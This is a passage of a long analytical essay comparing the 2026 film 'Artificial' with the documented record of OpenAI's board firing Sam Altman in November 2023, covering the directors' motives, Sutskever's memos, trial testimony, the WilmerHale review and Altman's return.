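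Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. During the five days, some of Altman's supporters blamed the firing on the movement, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla in *The Information*, a technology news site. A film that leaves the two women out avoids repeating the charge but also omits their response. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they defended the dismissal as an attempt to make the board's oversight work, and blamed Altman's long-standing behavior.

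Their absence would also change the gender balance of the cast. Adams describes the film as being about "stunted boy-men", and Murati is the only woman from the real events whose role in it is established. Two of the four people who fired Altman were women.

### Who seems to make the decision

Building the story around Sutskever makes sense. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, he was the only one who worked at OpenAI, and the other three had no majority without him. He wrote the memos and told Altman he was fired. He also changed his position in public while the other three held theirs, which gives the actor playing him more to work with.

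Sutskever also needed the votes of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. With six directors in office, the motion required four votes, so any one of the three could have blocked it. Four votes were enough only because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left earlier in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. Sutskever testified that he compiled his memo on Altman because the independent directors had asked for it, so they were more than people he had to persuade.

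Reviews of the film describe a different chain of cause and effect. In Bautista's summary, Sutskever's misgivings about commercial products lead to the firing. The A.V. Club writes that Altman's push for growth forces Sutskever to stand up to "his loudest supporter" and put the company's future at risk. Both focus on Sutskever's conscience. Viewers who know only this version would conclude that Sutskever used the board to fire Altman.

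Told that way, the firing is a betrayal or an act of courage, depending on how the audience feels about Altman. The actual decision was a vote by a nonprofit's directors, most of whom held no equity and had never been close to him. They could have been right or wrong about his candor with no friendship at stake. After seeing the film, Gohil asks who should have the final say over technology that affects millions of people. OpenAI's answer in 2023 was the board. The film doesn't introduce half of the directors, so its audience can't judge whether that was a good answer.

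Treating the firing as Sutskever's decision also changes the ending, because his apology on 20 November then undoes it and Altman's return follows naturally. The other three directors didn't apologize with him. They were still in office the next day, negotiating Altman's return, and D'Angelo kept his seat under the agreement. Toner and McCauley gave up theirs but have continued to defend the vote.

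The film may have room for some of this, since the later scenes could include a board meeting with all four votes. But ScreenAnarchy's critic complains that even Sutskever, the protagonist, has only one trait, his focus on the task at hand, and ends up personifying idealism. If the main character is developed so little, the three independent directors are unlikely to get more than a few lines.

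## Why Altman was fired

In the film, Sutskever turns against Altman because the technology frightens him and Altman won't slow down. The A.V. Club describes Altman as having bet everything on "maximizing speed over safety". Gohil writes that Sutskever's fears gradually put the two men in conflict, and that Altman is charming but not trustworthy. Cheshire calls Garfield's Altman "forceful but duplicitous". These accounts combine two explanations for the firing, that Altman was reckless and that he was dishonest.

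The final trailer also mixes lying with carelessness. *Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'* (Strange, 2026) also describes a scene in which staff implore Altman to take AI safety more seriously, until the camera reveals that he is playing the mobile game Candy Crush and barely listening. In another scene, he protests that he isn't a scientist.

No public account of such a meeting has turned up, so the phone game is unsupported. But Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had made the underlying complaint, raising alarms about Altman not paying attention to the risks of AI. The other directors mostly complained that Altman had told them things that weren't true, some of them about safety. Misreporting the result of a safety meeting is a different fault from ignoring the meeting, and needs separate evidence.

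### The board's statement

The only reason the board gave for firing Altman on 17 November 2023 was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The word "safety" appears twice in OpenAI's announcement, both times when describing Murati's job.

Lightcap told staff in his memo of 18 November that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear is the better witness because he said he had checked the directors' reasoning before taking the job.

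The directors gave no public examples for six months. In May 2024, two days after her *Economist* article with McCauley appeared, Toner gave a long interview to the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. She also said he could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, and several of her examples do have one.

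### ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund

Toner said the board learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She repeated this in her video testimony at the Musk trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reported that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". She must have meant the board's outside members, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and knew about the launch.

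OpenAI's defenders answered that nobody had considered ChatGPT's launch important. Inside the company, it was a "low-key research preview". Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and was built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman told a United Nations conference that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection and had talked to the board about the company's plans for releasing models.

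Those replies make the silence look less sinister, but they don't show that anyone told Toner the date. The launch is a weak example of deceit and a better example of how little the outside directors heard about the company they were supposed to oversee.

Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund is better supported because both sides agree that Altman owned the fund, which invests in young AI companies and, according to Entrepreneur, was worth $175 million. Toner said he never told the board, even though he constantly presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that a director found out in the summer of 2023 after overhearing a conversation about the fund at a dinner party.

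OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he earned nothing from it. In March 2024 he gave up control to one of the fund's partners. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman legally owned the fund but had no personal stake in it, and his claim to have no financial interest was true of the fund. But the board was responsible for judging whether his ownership created a conflict of interest, including checking that he didn't profit from it, and it couldn't do that without knowing he owned the fund.

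Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out at the trial that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

### What the directors heard about safety reviews

These complaints come closest to the film's version of events. By late 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models and features before release. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

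The clearest example dates from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Unlike most of the complaints, this one depends on whether the committee approved the other two, not on anyone's impression of Altman's character. Its weakness is that the public knows about it mainly through one reporter's interviews with insiders. No detailed reply from Altman has turned up.

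Another complaint concerns a 2022 test in India, where Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the committee had approved it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the episode in a letter to Altman, noting that Microsoft had first denied the test and then admitted it. Microsoft ran the test, so Altman wasn't solely responsible for the failure to wait for approval. According to Hagey, the directors were bothered that they heard about it from an employee and not from Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment one of the red flags that led to the firing.

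The best-documented case of alleged dishonesty concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing. Murati testified in a deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." Her account is firsthand, but Altman made the statement to her, not to the directors, so it is stronger evidence that he was dishonest with colleagues than that he was not candid with the board, as the board's statement charged.

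Molo went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Sutskever's deposition doesn't establish that, because he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published an academic paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions. One passage compared Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its chatbot, with OpenAI, whose launch of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry. Altman complained to colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, while US regulators were investigating the company.

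Altman had a reasonable objection, and Sutskever shared it. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever calls Toner's conduct "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed Toner's departure from the board with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to fire Altman. This does not fit easily into the film's quarrel between a frightened scientist and a reckless executive, because Sutskever briefly sided with Altman against a director who worked on AI risk professionally.

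Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. According to press reports, he told them that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley said was false. Altman's side admitted to clumsiness but not to manipulation. In March 2024 he said he could have handled the dispute "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

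Early coverage of the crisis heavily emphasized the paper. Toner thinks the press overplayed it, and the timing supports her. In remarks quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said that by October 2023 the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. The quarrel over the paper can't have started that discussion, though it may well have hardened the directors' view, since they could compare what Altman had told each of them.

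Taylor, speaking for OpenAI, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to the WilmerHale review and, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), to the "over 95% of employees" who had asked for Altman's return. Neither point rebuts her examples. Most of those employees had no way of knowing what Altman had told the board.

### What Sutskever put in his memos

Sutskever's memo about Altman begins with a charge of lying, of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". At the deposition, the lawyers went through several of its sections:

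- One is about the GPT-4 Turbo conversation, under a heading that accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion.
- Another says he set people against each other. The examples include Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario.
- A third concerns Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. Sutskever said Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run.
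- A fourth accuses Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback.

Only the Turbo section deals with a safety process. The others are about management, and some of the grievances were years old. Sutskever wrote, for example, that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had taken no firm position. Sutskever testified that he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions but thought Altman should have rejected them outright. He was complaining about Altman's indecision, and in this dispute he opposed Amodei, who left in 2020 to start a company with a stronger emphasis on safety.

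The memo relied heavily on Murati. She supplied most or all of the screenshots, including text messages between Altman and Brockman, as well as stories that Sutskever passed on without checking. The memo said that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Paul Graham, its co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever also repeated something Murati had told him about Brockman's departure from Stripe. He never asked Brockman about it, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

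He gave the same answer about other people he had named as witnesses. The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to some of them, such as the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had, and he couldn't recall discussing it with the other directors. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. By 2025 he had come to value firsthand knowledge, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the Turbo episode, he said no.

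These admissions weaken the memo as proof of what Altman did, but much less as evidence of why the directors acted, because they weighed it alongside their own experience of him. Murati has now confirmed the Turbo conversation under oath, so that section of the memo no longer depends on Sutskever's word.

Sutskever said in the deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He didn't call this planning, because removal hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left in 2023. According to Reuters, he told the jury in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time". A year of waiting for a friendlier board is compatible with fear that grew slowly, as Gohil describes it in the film, but it doesn't look like a sudden crisis of conscience. It also implies a more calculating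 man than the one most critics saw on screen.

### The testimony of May 2026

The jury heard four former colleagues describe Altman in similar terms within a week. Murati's recorded testimony came on 6 May. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She said he was at times deceptive with her and others, and that her criticism was "completely management related". According to Wales, the film's Murati turns against Altman because he puts profit before safety, a motive that the real Murati's sworn testimony contradicts.

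McCauley's deposition followed on 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, repeated crises caused by Altman's behavior, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She said other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

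Toner said there was "no one single cause". In the testimony that Ortutay and O'Brien quote, she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. She said the discussions about firing him began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. On 11 May, Sutskever testified about his memo.

Altman testified the next day and rejected all four accounts. The Mendocino Voice reported that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

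The four witnesses do not independently confirm one another, because Sutskever got much of his material from Murati, and the directors got much of theirs from both. All four may also have reasons to criticize Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever also had good reasons to soften his account, and he did not do so on the central accusation. He testified in 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. Altman had his own interest in how the events were described, and he had more to lose than any of the four.

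### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified.

According to the summary that OpenAI published, the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

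Taylor told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), he says the breakdown also involved Brockman, though the corresponding sentence in the published summary doesn't mention him.

The published summary's phrase "breakdown in trust" doesn't establish who was at fault. The directors could have lost trust in Altman because he lied to them or because they misjudged him. WilmerHale's finding that the November statement "accurately recounted" the directors' reasons establishes what they believed, but not whether Altman had in fact been less than candid. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" sets a low bar for keeping him, since very little conduct would leave a board with no choice but to fire a chief executive.

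Toner and McCauley wished the new directors well but disputed the implication that the matter was closed. "As we told the investigators," they wrote in a joint statement, "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." Two months later, in *The Economist*, they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion about Altman's conduct and had kept the report from employees and the public.

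Sutskever, whom WilmerHale had interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But he said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### The report about Q*

The film's explanation would be much stronger if OpenAI had made a secret breakthrough, and for a few days in November 2023 it seemed to have made one. On 22 November, the day after OpenAI announced the agreement on Altman's return, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery was linked to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. This mattered because language models at the time often failed at multi-step reasoning. Altman had added to the speculation by telling a conference, the day before he was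 fired, that he had recently been in the room for a major advance.

Reuters based the story on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter, which it described as one item on a longer list of the directors' grievances. *The Verge* then cited a person who said the board had never received the letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the project existed but doesn't show whether it contributed to the firing.

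Q* existed, and later reporting connected it to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. But its existence is poor evidence that it caused Altman's firing. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and Toner left Q* out of her examples in 2024, though it would have been the most dramatic one. WilmerHale's finding about safety and the pace of development also counts against Q* as the cause. If the film shows news of a breakthrough prompting the directors to act, the evidence does not support that account of their motive.

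### Three claims inside the film's explanation

The record shows that the directors believed Altman had misled them, but whether they were right is contested. The evidence favors their claim that the outside directors got wrong or incomplete information. Altman owned the Startup Fund, and if Hagey's account of the three GPT-4 enhancements is accurate, he told the board something false about a matter it was relying on him to report. Intent is harder to establish. Altman says there were misunderstandings, and an executive who talks to many people quickly and dislikes conflict can repeatedly contradict himself without planning to deceive anyone. The directors respond that after enough of these incidents his intent stopped mattering, because they couldn't do their job either way. A scene in which Altman knowingly lies to the board would therefore take the directors' side on intent, where the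 public evidence is weakest.

**Some of the alleged deception was about safety.** The evidence that Altman was accused of this is strong. Toner made the charge publicly in 2024, Murati gave a specific example under oath, and Sutskever put the same example in his memo before the firing. WilmerHale ruled out concern about the safety of OpenAI's products as a reason for the firing, but this doesn't contradict the accusations, because a director can be satisfied with a product and still object to a false report of how the company checked it.

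David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made that argument at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, but his reasoning holds even if Molo's assumptions were false, because a safety review is only useful to a board that can believe what it is told about the result.

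There is only weak evidence that fear of AGI caused the firing. Fortune (2025) noted that the first explanations of the firing mentioned Altman's communication with the board "particularly regarding AI safety". Karen Hao has reported that Sutskever told directors he didn't think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI, and that Murati was uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to it. These worries were about Altman as well as AGI. Sutskever could have had the same fears about the technology and still been content with a chief executive he trusted.

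The other three directors have publicly cited concerns about honesty and oversight, and Murati has said her own objections were about management. Hagey's reporting is consistent with these accounts. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey traced the firing to power struggles, among other causes, after dozens of interviews with insiders.

The film's explanation also resembles the one from Altman's supporters who blamed effective altruism for the firing, with the sympathies reversed. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's findings, thezvi accuses Altman's allies of spreading a false narrative about the firing and exploiting effective altruism's bad reputation to do it. He is hardly neutral and says that anonymous sources have since confirmed his own account. But the accusation shows how the film's version weakens the board's case. If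 fear made the board act, a viewer who thinks the fear was exaggerated can dismiss the firing without asking whether Altman had told the board the truth.

McCauley testified that the stakes were rising and that the board couldn't rely on what its chief executive told it, but she didn't say that AGI was about to escape. Directors who expect a dangerous technology will tolerate less dishonesty than directors of an ordinary software company. Fear of AGI may therefore explain why the board dismissed Altman over his alleged lies instead of watching him more closely.

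## How the firing was prepared and carried out

The four directors spent several weeks planning Altman's dismissal and about half an hour carrying it out. They did most of it by phone, email and video call. Cheshire calls the crux of the film a "boardroom battle", but the known accounts of the real firing don't mention a boardroom.

### The private talks

As far as outsiders know, Sutskever made the first move. According to Keach Hagey, he emailed Toner in late September 2023 to ask if she could talk the next day, which was unusual because the two barely spoke outside board meetings. On the phone he was evasive, and the most useful thing he told her was to talk to Murati more. Toner did, and Murati described how Altman managed the company.

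Fortune (2025) describes the firing as "an effort led by Sutskever", which fits how it began better than what followed. The independent directors already had doubts of their own, and they asked him for evidence. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever had also been tracking how the board might vote and waiting until, in his words, "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Adams writes that in the film, Sutskever is absorbed in his laptop and doesn't notice Altman manipulating everyone around him.

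Hagey reports that after the vote, the other three directors told Sutskever they had worried he was a spy sent to test their loyalty. The worry was reasonable, since he had worked with Altman for almost eight years and had at one point in October supported removing Toner from the board.

### The self-deleting email

Sutskever sent the independent directors his memo about Altman by disappearing email. At his deposition, he said he had feared a leak, but when Musk's lawyer asked what harm that would do, he called his fear "a generalized concern". He also said he had kept the discussions from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear."

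By then the directors already knew he thought they should fire Altman. He believed he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati but couldn't be certain. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

The precaution seems to have worked, since there is no sign that Altman saw the memo before he was fired. Both memos survived, however. The Altman memo became Exhibit 19 in Musk's lawsuit, and Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo, which Musk's lawyers complained they had never received.

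Secrecy also made the memo weaker evidence. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, could have quickly confirmed or denied the GPT-4 Turbo story, but asking him would have revealed that the directors were investigating his boss.

Toner gave the fullest defense of the secrecy in her May 2024 podcast interview. She said that if Altman had suspected what the directors were planning, he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board and stop them from reaching a vote. So the directors planning the firing told almost no one except their lawyers.

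The vote count supports her, because the motion needed all four votes. If Altman had pushed Toner out and an ally of his had taken her seat, the motion would have failed without his having to break any rule.

### The vote and the call to Murati

In Hagey's account, the four directors met by video on the afternoon of Thursday 16 November and voted to fire Altman. They also removed Brockman from the board, because they thought Murati was unlikely to accept the top job if she had to answer to him. If so, what Sutskever had written about Brockman was not their only reason for removing him.

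They called Murati that evening, and she agreed to serve as interim chief executive. She asked why they were firing Altman, but they wouldn't tell her, even though she had supplied most of the screenshots. She also asked whether they had told Nadella. They hadn't, and they decided she would inform Microsoft shortly before the announcement.

Her later claim that she fought the decision can still be true, since she may have agreed to take over for the company's sake and then tried to reverse the firing. But she was the successor the plan depended on having ready the next day.

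Sutskever, meanwhile, texted Altman and asked to talk at noon on Friday.

### Friday 17 November

Brockman posted the most precise timeline on X that night, on behalf of himself and Altman. He was an angry participant, but he wrote it within hours and had the text messages in front of him. His times are Pacific.

At noon Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. In 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Altman is in a Las Vegas hotel, getting ready to go to the Formula 1 Grand Prix, and responds to Sutskever by asking how he can help.

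Altman confirmed the setting in a January 2025 blog post, "Reflections", writing that he was in a Las Vegas hotel room when he was "fired by surprise on a video call", and that the board published its statement right after the call. The line about helping is less certain. Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews, according to 中国企业家杂志, but only five people were on the call, and the retelling doesn't identify who remembered the words.

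At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and four minutes later he sent a link. Brockman was told that he had been removed from the board but was vital to the company and would keep his job, and that Altman had been fired. OpenAI published its announcement around the same time. Brockman wrote that the management team, apart from Murati, found out shortly afterwards.

Reports differ on how much warning Microsoft got. Axios, citing one unnamed person, said Microsoft learned the news a minute before the public did. Two weeks later, Charles Duhigg wrote in *The New Yorker* that an OpenAI executive had called during Nadella's weekly meeting with senior leaders to say the announcement would come within twenty minutes. Either way, Microsoft had no time to object or prepare a statement. The New York stock market was still open, and Microsoft's shares ended the day down almost 2%.

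The announcement made the process sound calmer than it had been. It said that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process" and that Brockman would be "stepping down" as chairman, although his colleagues had removed him without asking him. The next day, Fortune (2023) called the events an "abrupt, dramatic leadership shakeup".

Sutskever took questions from staff that afternoon. *The Information* reported that one employee asked him whether the firing was a coup. He said he understood the choice of word but disagreed, because the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When another employee asked if backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

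Brockman resigned the same day from the job the board had left him, writing to colleagues, "based on today's news, i quit."

### Why four directors could act alone

Brockman was chairman but had no veto. The bylaws allowed removal from the board by written consent, so the other four directors didn't have to call a meeting that he and Altman could delay, or attend and argue at. Firing Altman as chief executive was simpler still, because the board had appointed him and could replace him without proving misconduct.

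Nobody outside the board could overrule the directors. At an ordinary company, shareholders can vote the directors out. OpenAI's investors could complain, threaten to sue or take their money elsewhere, but had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

Brockman's exclusion is harder to defend than Altman's. Boards routinely discuss a chief executive's performance without him in the room. The board had a reason to leave Brockman out too, since the memo against him meant that he was also under discussion. But he was a fellow director, and he lost his seat without first hearing the case against Altman or the one against himself.

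### What the directors left out

WilmerHale faulted the directors for firing Altman without an inquiry and without advance notice to "key stakeholders". It also found that they did not anticipate that the firing would destabilize the company. The directors had just hired Emmett Shear, so he had no obvious reason to embarrass them, but he wrote that the process and communications around the firing had been "handled very badly".

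Sutskever's testimony helps explain the lack of preparation. He blamed the rush on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Sutskever denied Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer, but said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. That was a serious misjudgment by the only director in the group who saw those employees every day, and the other three had reason to rely on him to predict their reaction.

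In Hagey's account, the directors were counting on Murati to keep the staff calm while they looked for a permanent chief executive. They gave her less than a day to prepare and no explanation to pass on.

The directors could have said more in public, too. Hagey reports that they felt unable to disclose some of their most detailed evidence because naming the incidents would have exposed Murati as the source. That is a good reason for leaving out her screenshots, but not for staying silent about the Startup Fund, which they had learned about another way. Disclosing it would have given employees at least one concrete fact to argue over.

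Before the vote, the four directors probably couldn't have prepared people for the firing and still kept it secret. Microsoft had a close relationship with Altman, and a warning to Nadella might have reached Altman within the hour. The risk was much smaller after the vote on Thursday. Once they had signed consents, the directors could have removed Altman that night and spent the next morning calling investors and senior staff before any public announcement. A leak at that point would have been embarrassing, but it couldn't have changed the vote.

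The directors' fear of Altman's influence is also an argument against acting in secret. If they believed he could rally enough people to stop a vote, they should have expected him to rally the same people against its result. Secrecy protected the decision until noon on Friday, but after that the directors needed support from the employees and investors they had just surprised.

### The showdown in the film

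Cheshire mentions a "climactic showdown with Sutskever and OpenAI's board", in which Altman's personal power becomes increasingly crucial, but doesn't say where or when it takes place or which directors are there. Wales doesn't describe the scene. Gohil says only that the tension builds effectively later in the film and that much of the drama comes from conversations and shifting loyalties.

The scene's setting is not established, but Cheshire's wording suggests that Altman's power decides things in it, which fits the weekend better than the Friday call. Altman had no power on the call, because the board had already voted, prepared its statement and invited him to hear the result. Over the weekend, investors and staff were behind him.

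If the showdown is the firing itself, with everyone in one room, it replaces a brief video call with a confrontation that didn't happen. The scene would be labeled condensed if it also includes the earlier deliberations, and anything Altman and the directors say to each other face to face would be labeled unsupported. The change would also make the directors look fairer by letting Altman argue back, since the lack of a hearing is among the main complaints about the real process.

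The documented record would better support a weekend setting, since Altman returned to headquarters on the Sunday to negotiate. But one of the sharpest documented exchanges from those days was between the directors and OpenAI's executives, and Sutskever didn't describe Altman as present when he testified about it. A single scene with Altman facing the whole board would combine several meetings and calls, and might give him some of the executives' arguments.

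The real call would have suited the film's comedy. Gohil enjoyed how these powerful people behave when someone challenges their authority, and describes an Altman who seems remarkably confident even when the company's future is in doubt. Altman learned he had been fired while in a Las Vegas hotel room and, if Hao's account is right, offered to help. That response is very close to the character Gohil describes, and could be read as shock, good manners or calculation.

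### Sutskever's honesty and the secret

The A.V. Club describes the film's Sutskever as so "painfully earnest" that he can't lie, even when the company's future is at stake. For weeks, the real Sutskever hid from two close colleagues that he was working to remove one and had written a memo against the other.

No public evidence shows that Sutskever lied directly to Altman or Brockman during those weeks, though he did not send them the memos. His text asking Altman to talk at noon and his request to Brockman for a quick call were accurate but incomplete. When people finally asked him direct questions at the staff meeting, he answered more frankly than a careful executive would have.

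Sutskever's talk with Altman about removing Toner is the hardest case. If Hagey's dates are right, Sutskever had already approached Toner about Altman by then. He disapproved of her paper, so he may have meant what he told Altman. But even if he did, Altman would have taken the conversation as a sign that Sutskever was on his side, and it was misleading to let him go on thinking so.

The announcement is awkward for the four directors because they accused Altman of a lack of candor while describing Brockman's removal as "stepping down". The two faults aren't equal, since a chief executive owes the board the accurate information it needs to supervise him, and directors have no matching duty to warn him that they may fire him. But the directors were also addressing employees and the public, who had no other source at that moment, and gave them a softened account of Brockman's removal.

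An earnest person can still keep secrets. Sutskever believed that Altman would block the directors if he found out, and that the mission mattered more than a colleague's right to know. Someone with strong principles could reach that conclusion and feel terrible about it. ScreenAnarchy complains that the film makes reality more "morally and ethically black-and-white" than it is, and a hero who can't lie is a good example. If the film leaves out the self-deleting email and the weeks of private calls, it omits the real Sutskever's decision about how much deception his cause justified, which he had to make while still working with both men.

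## How Altman returned

The directors took Altman back because, by the night of Tuesday 21 November, almost nobody they needed would go along with the firing, though the board still had the legal power to keep him out. Cheshire sums up the film's version as Altman's "fast and successful campaign to turn the tables" on the board. Altman did campaign that weekend from his house in San Francisco, according to *The New York Times*, with advice from friends such as Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. But the directors approached him first. Altman told *The Verge* later that month that some of them had called him on Saturday morning, less than a day after firing him, and asked whether he would discuss coming back. He said his first reaction was defiance.

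### The executives' ultimatum

The trouble began on Friday evening, when Murati and the other executives the board had left in charge gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign. The directors did neither. Murati was asking for an explanation in front of her colleagues, and the directors were withholding it in part to protect her as a source.

In his deposition, Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it "even more directly than that". *The New York Times* reported that, just before Toner's reply, Jason Kwon told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die.

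Toner defended her reasoning in *The Wall Street Journal* that December. She said a company lawyer had tried to convince the directors that they would be breaking the law if they stayed on and OpenAI fell apart. She answered that OpenAI was an unusual organization whose mission came first. She had a point about the structure, since OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But she had made her original remark to people who needed a reason to stay, and they heard that the board might let their company fail. The remark was in the employee letter by the Monday after Altman was fired.

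Sutskever disagreed with her. He testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

### Murati, then Shear

By Saturday the directors were discussing their resignations. *The Verge* reported that they had agreed in principle to resign but then let a 5pm deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's office and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge. The two sides couldn't agree on replacements for the directors, who wanted successors capable of standing up to him.

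By then Murati was no longer on the board's side, and Bloomberg reported that she planned to rehire both Altman and Brockman. That night Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear. She had held the job for "less than a weekend", according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*.

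Shear was a risky choice given employees' mood. Two months earlier, he had written on X that he wanted AI development to slow to a small fraction of its speed. That view may have appealed to the directors, but it was unlikely to win over the employees building AI. *The Verge* reported that employees refused to attend a meeting with him.

He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to look into the firing. Then, like the executives before him, he began asking the directors to explain their decision. Bloomberg reported that he told people he would leave unless the board gave him its reasons in writing. This seems inconsistent with his public statement that he had checked those reasons before taking the job. Perhaps the directors had given him an outline without the evidence, or he wanted something he could show the staff. His term lasted about two days, and he spent much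 of it helping to arrange Altman's return.

Nadella didn't get a clear explanation either. At the trial in May 2026, he called the firing "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candor, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever, testifying the same day, said the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". If he meant advice to say as little as possible, following it hurt the board more than Altman's own actions that weekend.

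### The call with Anthropic

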